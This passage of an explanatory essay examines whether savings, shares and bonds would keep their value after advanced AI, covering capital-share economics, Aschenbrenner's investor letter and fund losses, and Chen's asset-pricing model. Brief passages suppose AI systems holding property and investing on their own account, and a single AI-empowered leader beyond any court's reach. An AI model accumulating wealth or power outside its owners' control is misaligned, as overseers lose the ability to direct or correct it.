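Anyone who didn't receive a cheque would need savings, but perhaps not much. Trammell expects that if capital becomes productive enough to replace most workers, returns will be high or prices will fall fast, so "a little bit of savings will save a lot of people" even without redistribution. This makes Musk's advice risky for the people most likely to need help. Someone with $10,000 in the bank could buy the couple's basic goods for 25 years, while someone who had followed Musk's advice and spent the money would have to hope for a cheque. Varghese also notes that by the time people learn what their retirement will cost, they may have only a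 few working years left to make up a shortfall.

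## The view that ownership would survive and matter more than before

The blogger L Rudolf L, who expects nearly the opposite of what Musk does, argues that money will buy more than ever if machines can do all the work. At present, rich people often can't turn money into results because they first have to find talented people and persuade them to help. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin two years before SpaceX existed and funded it better for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. Once AI is better than the best engineers, anyone with enough money can run as many copies of it as they like.

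The same change would close the usual routes out of poverty, since neither a good job nor a new company would make anyone rich. L Rudolf L also argues that modern states look after their citizens partly because a strong economy needs educated and fairly free workers, and that AI would remove that motive. Alexander summarises this political argument and replies to it in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. L Rudolf L's best case is a society like Norway, but much richer and more unequal, and living off AI instead of oil.

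In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) use economics to reach a similar conclusion. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality keeps growing unless heavy taxes or shocks such as wars interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world in which machines do everything.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* assumes that owners will still be able to collect what their capital earns. Lermen denies this, and *Dos Capital* lists it among the essay's unstated assumptions. The essay's stated aim is "just to explore what follows" from Piketty's model if AI brings about an economy that grows by accumulating capital. Patel was less guarded when he cross-posted it, writing that full automation would probably lead to ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors controlling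 all the galaxies. The essay supports a claim about what shares would be worth if they survived, but gives no reason to think they would.

### Why wages would stop correcting inequality

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. In developed countries it has historically ranged from 20% to 40%. It matters for inequality because wealth is much less equally distributed than wages. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth.

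They argue that the accumulation of capital has so far mostly corrected itself. A third hammer is little use to a worker with two hands, so extra hammers earn their owners less and less, while each pair of hands becomes more valuable. They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If every owner keeps digging new ones, the price of water eventually falls by a larger proportion than the quantity rises, so the owners' combined income drops and everyone else gets cheap water.

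Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms switch between machines and workers when their relative cost changes. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, σ is 2. A standard production function with a constant elasticity is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is capital's share of income at the start, when we set K and L to 1. If machines and workers each earn what one more unit of them adds to output, then

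capital income ÷ wages = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ.

If σ is 2 and capital per worker grows by 1%, the return on each machine falls by about 0.5% relative to the wage. Owners have 1% more machines, which more than offsets the lower return, so their share of income rises. If σ is 0.5, the same growth lowers the return by about 2% relative to the wage, and the owners' share falls. The dividing line is σ = 1, where ρ is zero and the shares stay constant.

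With a starting capital share of 40%, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity σ | Capital share after capital per worker grows 10-fold | After it grows 100-fold | Wage after 100-fold growth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.7% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 68% | 87% | 4.6 times |
| Unlimited | 87% | 99% | unchanged |

Labour's share of income can fall without wages falling. When σ is 2, workers earn over four times as much as before but receive only 13% of total income. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), where workers and AI share a limited amount of other equipment, more AI reduces labour's share whenever the elasticity exceeds 1 but reduces wages only when it exceeds about 3.

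Most evidence puts today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour in the United States. They expect AI to change this because robots that can swing hammers would end the shortage of people to do so. They define full automation as a world in which machines are plentiful and could make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work in such a world, perhaps for very high wages.

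The condition that machines can do everything is a strong one. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the wage share collapses in models of automation only if AI can eventually do all jobs. Even then, Trammell told Patel, labour's share could stay high if people quickly tired of machine-made goods and spent most of their money on human services.

But people who tire of such goods also have less reason to save. Anyone who always wants more machines, for example to settle other star systems, will save more and eventually own most of the wealth. The capital share of the whole economy would then be close to the capital share of that person's spending, which is nearly 100%. Patel thinks a few people like this would be enough and gives Elon Musk as an example.

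### Whether capital's share would reach 100%

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but he thinks a share of 100% requires much stronger assumptions. Investors stop adding machines once the return no longer covers depreciation and the reward they want for waiting. AI hardware can lose 30% of its value in a year, mainly because better hardware replaces it. If investors also want 3% for waiting, a machine has to earn 33% of its value a year. For capital to take all income, the return must stay above 33% however many machines there are. The progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete, which raises the return investors need.

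In the production function above, how far the capital share rises depends on the starting return. With σ at 2 and a starting capital share of 40%, the return falls as machines accumulate, but never below 40% of its initial level. If the return starts at 50% a year, it reaches Albrecht's hurdle when capital per worker has grown about fivefold, and the capital share stops rising at 61%. If the return starts at 80%, the share stops at 97%. If it starts above about 82%, it never falls to the hurdle, and the share approaches 100%.

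Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone doesn't take labour's share to zero. That matters a lot if capital's share is 61%, because workers still earn a large part of a bigger economy, but very little if it is 97%. Trammell says in his essay for Forethought that a labour share that settled below 5% would have much the same consequences as zero. The consequences would also be much the same if a few star entertainers earned most of the remaining wages.

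The robots in Trammell's earlier example each build one new robot a year, so they earn 100% before depreciation and would easily clear the hurdle. But if robots became much cheaper every year, their owners would lose money on the ones they already had, and the hurdle would be higher. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and land or energy could still run short.

### Two fortunes over thirty years

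Suppose one person has $10,000 and another has $1 million. The table shows what they would have after 30 years, depending on whether the poorer one can still earn a wage:

| Circumstances | Smaller fortune | Larger fortune | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both earn 5%, and the poorer person also saves $20,000 a year from wages | $1.4 million | $4.3 million | 3 to 1 |
| No wages, both earn 20% | $2.4 million | $237 million | 100 to 1 |
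| No wages, the larger fortune earns 25% | $2.4 million | $808 million | 340 to 1 |
| No wages, both earn 20%, but the poorer person spends a quarter of the return | $0.7 million | $237 million | about 360 to 1 |

At 20% a year, both fortunes multiply about 237 times, and their ratio stays at 100 to 1. In the first row, the poorer person catches up almost entirely through wages. Once wages are gone, the poorer person can catch up only by saving a larger part of the return or by investing better.

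Trammell and Patel expect rich people to do better because they already save more and can invest in young private companies that small savers can't buy. The share of American corporate capital in private companies has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The richest 1% of American households already own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Even if every kind of asset did equally well, the Gini coefficient for American incomes would rise towards 0.75. The highest that any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

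Differences between countries could become lasting in the same way. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive. If workers no longer limit production, a country's income would depend mostly on the capital it started with. Natural resources would help less than one might expect, since they earn only about 5% of world income.

Alexander suggests in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that people who expect enormous growth should hold shares rather than bonds. He prefers index funds, which hold a little of every large company, to AI shares, because the spread of computers did not make IBM's shareholders rich and because Nvidia's chip designs are intellectual work that a superintelligence could replace.

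### Whether today's owners would own the new capital

An index fund helps only if it holds the companies that become important. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that humanity could begin the transition owning all the capital, keep the rule of law throughout, and still finish with a tiny share of it. He cites the landed aristocracy as a precedent, since it began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power but still lost its dominance.

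Millidge thinks most of the growth in such periods goes to new companies in new industries. Many of these companies need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the shares and index funds can't buy much. Investors also can't tell in advance how valuable a new kind of business is, so they let some of the gains go to whoever runs it, which in future could be an AI with its own money.

Small losses of this kind compound. Suppose the economy grows so much in each round that nearly all wealth is new, and existing owners capture 99% of it. After 100 rounds, the original owners would have about 37% of the total. Millidge thinks existing owners would probably capture less than 50% per round, which would leave the original owners with less than 0.1% after ten rounds.

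The original owners could still become very rich. If the economy grew tenfold in each of five rounds and their share halved each time, they would end up 3,125 times richer, with 3% of the economy. Millidge expects people to live far better even as they lose control of the economy. A saver who wanted a comfortable retirement might hardly notice her smaller share, unless she was bidding against the new owners for land.

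Trammell replies, in his interview with Patel, that buying a share of the whole economy is not so hard. Leaving out tiny companies, private companies make up well under 20% of the market value of American companies. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. AI may also make public listings cheaper by handling the required disclosures. Patel is less sure, since the stock market has become much more concentrated in a few technology companies. He guesses that Nigeria doesn't own much of Anthropic or of the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix.

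The main disagreement is about who will own the AI entrepreneurs. Trammell and Patel note that new fortunes have so far gone partly to founders and not only to past investors. They expect this to end when the founders are AI systems, because AI systems are themselves capital that somebody owns. This answers Beren Millidge's objection if every AI works for an owner. If some AIs can hold property and invest on their own account, they could take the place of human founders, and part of the new wealth would still not go to past investors. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build such AIs, but he thinks they could come about by mistake, through hostile people, or because companies gradually allow their systems more autonomy.

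### Whether politics would leave the order alone

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander gives several reasons to doubt that the ranking of fortunes would stay fixed. Families divide their wealth, so if a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth. He doesn't put much weight on this, because some rich people would keep their fortunes whole. He also imagines that investments might at first grow a thousandfold a year. Someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all would have only the next payment. The widest gap might eventually be between the old, who had centuries to invest, and the young.

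His strongest reason is that governments might step in, which he considers "pretty likely". Voters may put up with billionaires while the economy needs entrepreneurs, but they might feel differently about immortal ones who do nothing. Taxes could gradually reduce an old fortune's share of all wealth without a sudden confiscation. If the economy grew 20% a year and taxes held the fortune's growth to 15%, its share would fall by 72% in 30 years.

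L Rudolf L would answer that states will have little reason to listen to voters they no longer need. Trammell and Patel respond that people can get power from their ability to destroy things, as well as from being needed for production. They mention engineered viruses as a worrying example, and hope that some milder form of leverage could secure ordinary people a say. A commenter on their essay objected that a virus threatens people far more than data centres, and that a government which feared such attacks might prefer to have fewer people. This is a good objection to relying on viruses, but voters would not need threats if they passed the taxes while the economy still needed their work.

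Alexander has since questioned how much the frozen ranking would matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls a future in which oligarchs own everything a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and limitless plenty. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, he calculates that if the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. Redistributing 1% of all wealth would then keep people with no savings as well off as today, and after million-fold growth 0.0001% would be enough. In the United States, charity already redistributes about 2% of income and government about 25%. He makes an exception for people who lose their jobs before the economy has grown much, who may need savings to get through a very bad period.

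These figures concern how well people live, whereas Trammell and Patel are writing about who owns what, so the figures and their claims could both be correct. Alexander's savers also need their shares to grow as fast as the economy, which Millidge doubts would happen.

### Redistributing ownership without abolishing it

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, published by the research group Epoch AI, compare ways for a state to share the gains. They set aside how it would raise the money and rank the proposals by how much control citizens get over the capital:

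| Proposal | What citizens receive | How they influence the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash | They elect the governments that tax and regulate them |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on shares that the state owns | The state also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote the shares themselves |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Particular machines or buildings, with a device to control them | They can shut down or even destroy their own equipment |

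The last proposal is deliberately extreme, and its proponents acknowledge that it could be very dangerous if done badly. It is meant to replace the strike. Workers can now stop production by staying at home, and owners with a switch could stop it by switching off their machines.

Shares would ease Imas's worry about depending on whichever politician controls the payment, and shareholders would keep receiving dividends if the company moved abroad. But Trammell and Ho think people may be too pessimistic about cash payments. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. Citizens could also use a basic income to buy shares themselves. The case for giving them shares directly is that many people might save too little, that widespread ownership protects everyone from a few powerful owners, and that a large fund can invest more cheaply than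 millions of small savers.

A government could spread ownership without cancelling anyone's claims. Trammell suggested to Patel that a state could levy a broad tax, buy shares in a company such as Anthropic and hand them out. He thought this better than expropriating whichever company happened to be famous. Existing shareholders would pay the tax, but their shares would remain valid.

Even a small levy could have a large effect over time. Suppose the state takes 2% a year from each of the two fortunes growing at 20% and divides the proceeds equally between the two people. After 30 years the ratio would be about 3 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. The levy would narrow the gap roughly as much as the wage did before, as long as it didn't reduce investment.

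Albrecht argues that taxing returns on capital would lower wages. If savers insist on 3% after tax and the state takes half of their return, they will invest only where they can earn 6% before tax. The country ends up with fewer machines per worker, and wages fall until machines earn 6%. A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it. His objection is strongest while most people still live on wages. As capital's share of income rises, workers have less wage income to lose and more to gain from a share of the tax revenue.

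Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would slow growth and that owners would try to escape the tax. If capital earns 5% a year, an investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the high-tax one. At 100%, it takes less than a year. In a later note, they add that in a simple model, a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. But it would let ownership of capital become more concentrated, so they still favour taxing large fortunes at higher rates.

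A state that handed out shares would also have to decide whether people could sell them. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* criticises a scenario in which the wealthy gain control of resources in space because people are allowed to trade their claims on those resources for assets on Earth. The post points out that lawmakers would be choosing to allow such trades. A ban would keep ownership widely spread, but people could never sell their shares, only live off them.

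## The view that claims would survive in law but lose most of their value

Old claims could lose most of their value without anyone deciding that they should, whereas a government has to decide to tax or redistribute wealth. Higher interest rates and new competitors could cause the loss even if courts and registers worked perfectly and bondholders received every payment on time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, set out a drastic version of this view in a letter to investors on 24 November 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that Aschenbrenner expects full superintelligence in 2028 and thinks most of today's companies will lose their value before it arrives. His claims about bonds and shares rest on standard arithmetic.

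### Why expected growth raises interest rates

People who expect to be much richer next year have less reason to save this year. Many would rather borrow and spend now, so lenders can charge more. Economists usually write this as

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Impatience, ρ, is the return people would want for waiting a year if their consumption stayed the same. σ measures how quickly the value people place on an extra dollar falls as they get richer. (It is unrelated to the elasticity between machines and workers, which economists also call σ.) Someone who doubles her consumption values an extra dollar half as much if σ is 1, and a quarter as much if σ is 2.

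The rule comes from comparing a dollar spent now with a dollar saved. Suppose a person consumes c this year and c(1 + g) next year, and values an extra dollar at c^(−σ). If she saves a dollar, she gives up c^(−σ) today. Next year she gets 1 + r dollars, each worth [c(1 + g)]^(−σ), and she divides the total by 1 + ρ because she had to wait. She stops adjusting her savings when the two sides are equal, which gives

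1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ.

For small rates this is almost the same as the simpler rule. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1.5% a year gives a real interest rate of 2.5%, and growth of 9% gives 10%. If σ were 2, growth would need to rise by only 3.75 percentage points, instead of 7.5, to raise the interest rate by the same amount.

The rule assumes that lenders expect to share in the growth. If they expected others to get all of it, they might save more, and interest rates could fall.

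### What higher rates do to bonds

The simplest long bond is a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at the end. If the yield is y, a payment of $1 in 30 years costs 1/(1 + y)^30 today. For an inflation-linked bond of this kind, that is 47.7 cents at a real yield of 2.5% and 5.7 cents at 10%, so the holder loses 88%. The loss is much smaller on bonds that mature sooner:

| Years to maturity | Loss if the real yield rises from 2.5% to 5% | To 10% | To 20% |
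|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| 10 | 21% | 51% | 79% |
| 30 | 51% | 88% | 99% |

The link to inflation doesn't help, because shop prices might not have risen. The fall would come as soon as investors expected the growth, possibly years before it happened.

Even if growth stayed high for only five years, with real rates at 31% before returning to 2.5%, the 30-year bond would still lose 71% of its value. A saver with one-year bonds would do much better, since she would lose little at first and could then reinvest at the new rate. Long-term fixed-rate claims are therefore the ones in danger, while a bank deposit whose interest rate rises with the market might even gain.

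### Why shares can go either way

The shortcut for valuing shares was D/(r − g), where D is next year's dividend. Suppose dividends grow exactly as fast as consumption, so that g means the same thing there as in the interest-rate rule. Putting the rule into the share formula then gives

price = D/[ρ + (σ − 1)g].

If σ is 1, growth doesn't affect the price. With ρ at 1%, a share about to pay $30 is worth $3,000 whether the economy grows by 1.5% or 9%. If σ is 2, the same share is worth $1,200 when growth is 1.5% and only $300 when it is 9%. So a company whose dividends grow as fast as the economy could still lose three-quarters of its market value in a boom. If σ is below 1, faster growth raises the price, and above some growth rate the formula gives no finite price.

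Few companies would grow exactly as fast as the economy. One that outgrew it for a decade could become many times more valuable, although it couldn't do so forever without becoming bigger than the economy. A company ruined by new competitors would lose nearly all its value, because most of a share's value usually comes from dividends many years away. With an interest rate of 6% and dividends growing at 3% a year, the $1,000 shareholding from the opening example would fall to $134 if the company stopped paying dividends after five years, even if interest rates didn't change. If the dividends immediately tripled and then stopped after the same five years, the shares would be worth $401.

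### Aschenbrenner's forecast, asset by asset

Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed up its own development. He forecasts that Anthropic's AI, Claude, will automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by that November. He expects AI researchers better than any human by the end of that year and superintelligence in 2028. He acknowledges that the curve behind the Claude forecast is an assumption rather than a fit to data, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026).

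According to the Tencent journalist 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, Aschenbrenner also concedes that AI may let researchers write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips. He thinks this will slow the acceleration without stopping it. He expects that from 2028 AI will help design chips, and robots will help build data centres, which would ease the shortage.

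As above, he argues against long bonds on the grounds that superintelligence would raise real interest rates and collapse the price of distant fixed payments. He describes a long-dated bond portfolio as being "wiped out" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*). That fairly describes a 30-year zero-coupon bond at a 20% real yield, but at 5%, which would already be a big change, the holder would still keep about half of the bond's value.

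People often buy gold when they don't trust governments to honour claims, because its value doesn't depend on anyone paying the owner. Aschenbrenner argues that gold would fail too. If AI made it possible to mine asteroids in the early 2030s, he writes, "gold will become ample, and prices will collapse". Landymore fairly calls this reasoning "extremely theoretical", since spacecraft would have to bring back a lot of gold cheaply within about five years. A more ordinary problem is that gold pays no interest. If safe bonds paid a real 10% a year, gold's real price would have to rise 61% in five years to match them.

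His argument about property has two parts. Robots make building very cheap, which lowers the price of existing buildings. They can also build anything anywhere, so being close to other buildings and people is worth less. The first part is hard to dispute if the robots arrive, but it leaves out the land, which cheap construction could make more expensive. The second part gives a reason for the price of land to fall, and it resembles Patel's argument about houses.

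Nvidia may be the most surprising name on Aschenbrenner's list, because the AI boom has made it so profitable. Like Alexander, he thinks AI could replace Nvidia's chip designs. He thinks it could also replace its engineers' knowledge and CUDA, the software that ties programmers to its chips. He writes that Nvidia "cannot survive in its current form for more than a few years" if AI keeps improving itself at the present pace. He applies the same reasoning to other chip designers, such as AMD, Broadcom and Arm.

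晓静 reports that more than 400 companies in the S&P 500 might end up with little value for related reasons. AI agents could do office work without opening Microsoft's programs, new ways of using AI could replace Apple's app store, and faster drug discovery could make Eli Lilly's patents less valuable. He expects the chipmaker TSMC to earn huge profits for several years before AI and robots erode its manufacturing advantage, like the company above whose dividends triple and then stop.

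Aschenbrenner also estimates how much value is exposed. American companies outside finance have a market value of about $77 trillion, and he attributes roughly $44 trillion of it, or 57%, to staff expertise and intellectual property, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026). Some of that value could survive, because a company whose own experts became redundant would save their salaries. But its competitors would probably cut their prices, and the company would then lose the saving.

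An index fund could still hold its value. Suppose the 400 companies make up half of the index by value and lose 80%. The fund breaks even if the other hundred rise by 80%, which is quite possible if they supply the boom. The bigger danger, which Millidge raised, is that the gains go to companies that aren't in the index yet.

Aschenbrenner prefers assets that earn back their cost before they become obsolete, such as memory chips and computing power, and assets that no technology can reproduce, such as the *Mona Lisa*. He also expects leading AI laboratories to keep their advantage, and compares them to makers of jet engines. Each new model can do work that the previous one couldn't, so customers keep paying for the newest even as older ones become cheap.

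This is the least convincing part of his argument. If AI can reproduce the expertise of Nvidia and Eli Lilly, it is not obvious why it couldn't reproduce Anthropic's. He might answer that the leading laboratory always has the best AI researcher, so it keeps pulling ahead. That could be true until 2028, but shareholders also need the profits to last after that and the laboratory to keep sharing them.

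虎嗅网 objects that much of his evidence comes from the AI companies themselves and that he extends a trend in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Grid connections, chip wear and the number of experiments could all slow that trend. White-collar workers who lose their jobs also vote and know how to organise, so governments might step in before prices finish collapsing. The same commentary points out that his forecast of collapsing prices depends on courts continuing to enforce contracts. Landymore reports that he plans to save up to buy galaxies, which Lermen thinks nobody will be able to do.

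### What his fund's results show

Dina reports that Situational Awareness lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. It was still up because it had gained 439% in the first half of the year, as Varun notes in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026). An investor who put in $100 at the start of January had $539 at the end of June and about $189 at the end of September, while one who put in $100 at the end of June had $35 at the end of September.

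Nearly all the damage happened in July, when the fund lost 67%. For every dollar of its investors' money, the fund held about $1.60 of shares and had sold short $1 of other shares, which means it had borrowed and sold them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A 25% fall in the shares it held and a 27% rise in the shares it had sold short would be enough to cause that loss.

Aschenbrenner's short positions were supposed to protect the fund. According to 晓静, he had bet against the memory-chip maker Micron to offset his holdings in its rivals SK Hynix and Kioxia, but Micron fell much less than they did. Software and outsourcing companies he had also bet against rose by 30% to 50%. According to 虎嗅网, the fund then sold about $16 billion of shares at a discount within 36 hours, and about a day later those shares jumped by 15% to 29%.

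None of this helps much in predicting 2028. Prices can move against a correct forecast long enough to ruin an investor who has borrowed. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran concluded in August that the problem was less the bet on AI than how large conviction had made the positions. Musk made a similar point after reading about the letter. 凤凰网 reports that he agreed superintelligence and robots would far surpass everything humans do, but said timing matters enormously for an investor on such a volatile curve.

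The gains are weak evidence too. Shares in memory and power companies rise when companies build a lot of data centres, whether or not a superintelligence ever runs in them. Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts are more relevant. Varun quotes Stephen Witt of The New Yorker, who writes that several have come true, including the predictions that AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks and that traditional software firms would struggle. This is a good reason to take Aschenbrenner's views on AI progress seriously, but it is weaker evidence about what gold or Apple shares would be worth after superintelligence.

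A better test of his 2028 date is his prediction that OpenAI and Anthropic will together have annualised revenue above $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic's was $81 billion in October 2026, and ifeng (凤凰网) calculates that reaching the target would take roughly sevenfold growth in about a year. If revenue fell far short, the 2028 date would look much less likely. His forecasts may not be impartial, since he was writing to his own investors and Anthropic was the fund's largest private holding.

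### Growth that goes to somebody else

Aschenbrenner's argument about bonds depends on lenders expecting to get richer. But many savers fear that AI will take their jobs even as it makes the economy grow. Economists call this displacement risk. Savers would like to insure against it by buying shares in the companies that displace them, but much of that capital belongs to founders and early investors, or will belong to companies that don't exist yet.

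In *Hedging the Singularity*, Andrew Chen (2026), an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, works out what this would do to share prices. AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline and a set of tests, and he lists its faults in a preface he wrote himself.

The model has one typical household, which trades listed shares, and a group of AI owners, whose private capital the household cannot buy. Each year there is a small chance p of a singularity, a sudden jump in what AI can produce. In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by half and halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Listed AI companies' dividends become 3.2 times as large and other listed companies' dividends 1.2 times as large, which raises the AI companies' share of all listed dividends from 15% to 32%.

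A household values an extra dollar more when it is poorer. Chen sets risk aversion, γ, to 4, so after a 25% loss an extra dollar is worth 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2, times as much. AI shares pay best when the household is short of money, so it will pay extra for them, as people do for insurance. The shares insure it only partially because it still can't buy the private capital.

Proposition 1 gives the price of a listed share as a multiple of its yearly dividend:

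price ÷ dividend = A/(1 − A), where A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ)mΓ].

β is the household's patience, set at 0.96, and g is growth in an ordinary year, set at 2%. ξ is the chance that a singularity kills everyone. m is the 3.2 for the value of money after a singularity, and Γ is the factor by which the share's dividends grow in one. Only Γ differs between AI shares and others. The formula needs A to be below 1; otherwise the household would pay any price for the insurance.

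It also assumes that a singularity leaves the ratio of price to dividend unchanged. For AI shares that can be badly wrong. At p = 1% with no extinction risk, the formula gives a ratio of about 76, while Chen's exact calculation gives 26.5. His exact results include these:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares, price ÷ dividend | Other shares, price ÷ dividend | AI shares relative to others |
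|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

The last two rows illustrate Proposition 2, that extinction risk narrows the gap. AI shares earn a premium because they insure the household against displacement, and that insurance is worthless if the household dies. A high price for AI shares could therefore reflect fear of displacement as well as optimism, and a lower price could reflect fear of extinction.

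Proposition 3 concerns politics. A sufficiently risk-averse household would give up some consumption to stop AI development if the bad outcome would leave it poorer than today, even if a singularity is more likely to help it than to hurt it. In Chen's example, the household gives up 1% of its consumption forever, although the good outcome has a 70% chance. If it could buy the private capital, it would share in the growth either way and let development continue.

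Chen warns that Proposition 3 is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. The extension assigns extinction a utility of zero, but its formula gives every level of consumption negative utility, so extinction counts as better than survival however much people consume. Even without extinction risk, the result requires a household that cannot insure itself and is very risk-averse, with γ set at 10 in the example.

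In the model, the household's saving condition implies that a 1% yearly chance of a singularity without extinction lowers the real interest rate on a riskless one-year bond from about 12.8% to 10.4%. Both rates are unrealistically high because γ is 4 and ordinary growth is 2%, but the rate falls, whereas Aschenbrenner predicts a rise. Savers who fear losing their income want bonds because bonds would still pay after the loss. Whether long bonds collapse therefore depends on whether their buyers expect to gain from the growth.

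Ordinary companies also do better in Chen's model than in Aschenbrenner's letter. Their dividends rise by a fifth in a singularity, and the household mainly loses income from work. If AI also ruined 400 large companies, shares outside AI would be worth less than the table shows, and the premium on AI shares would be larger.

The assumption that households can't buy private AI capital has been less accurate since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. It still holds for companies that don't exist yet, and for those Chen suggests government transfers. In a more extreme example, total consumption grows tenfold while the household's own halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners would leave the household consuming 3.5 times as much as before, even if more than a quarter of the money were wasted.

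### When a repricing feels like a rupture

A saver who never sells a bond still gets every payment after its price falls 88%, and the price will recover if the boom ends early. Cancelling the bond would end the payments and permanently eliminate its value.

A repricing also makes it easier for the debtor to repay. Suppose a government owes the equivalent of one year's national income in 30-year real bonds that yield 2.5%, and the economy then grows by 9% a year. When the bonds mature, the debt would equal about 16% of a year's national income. The government would have little reason to default on it, although any new borrowing would cost far more.

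But holders who have to sell before maturity can lose most of their money. Suppose a couple put $50,000 into 30-year zero-coupon real bonds, planning to sell after five years and buy a flat. If the real yield has risen from 2.5% to 10% by then, they get about $9,700 in today's money instead of the $56,600 they expected.

Investors who have borrowed may be forced to sell, as Aschenbrenner's fund was in July, and so may banks. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after rising interest rates had cut the value of its long-term bonds. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, owes its depositors $92 and keeps a fifth of its assets in ten-year zero-coupon bonds. If yields rise from 2.5% to 10%, those bonds lose about $10 of their value, and the bank's assets are worth less than it owes. Its depositors would then depend on the state's guarantee, so a fall in bond prices could leave other claims unpaid.

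Pension funds are safer than they look, because the pensions they owe are also due far in the future. If a fund's bonds fall by 88% and the present value of its pensions falls by the same percentage, the fund can still pay every pension it promised.

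## How sudden and how concentrated the transition would be

Bonds and shares can lose most of their value while courts keep working normally. Whether courts would keep working during the transition depends largely on how much time institutions have to adapt and how many actors have comparable AI.

Courts and legislatures are slow. Congress voided the gold clauses in June 1933, and the Supreme Court ruled on John Perry's bond in February 1935. If superintelligence followed human-level AI within a year, the transition would end before a court decided a case like his. The saver with the Treasury bond would receive two interest payments in that year, compared with twenty over a ten-year transition. The longer transition would also include five congressional elections and give her time to swap her long bond for short ones as the warnings mounted.

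The number of actors matters because the argument from overwhelming power needs a single one. If two governments and three companies have AI of similar quality, a company that ignores its shareholders still has to deal with a state that can overpower it. The two quantities give four combinations, each of which makes different losses likelier:

| | One leader | Several rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Non-enforcement, because no court can compel the leader; loss of use, if the leader stops selling scarce things for money | Price collapse, as interest rates jump and companies become obsolete within months; non-enforcement wherever rivals fight |
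| **Slow** | Cancellation by law, because the leader has years to get the rules changed | Gradual repricing, while many existing bonds mature on time and governments adjust taxes |

These are only tendencies. A leader that won quickly could cancel claims formally too, but it would hardly need to bother.

### How much faster AI research has become

A sudden transition would most likely come from AI speeding up its own development. At OpenAI in October 2026, AI agents completed without human help 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

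The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. This figure measures activity more than progress. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". They said the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people, but that AI had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

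Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the estimate.

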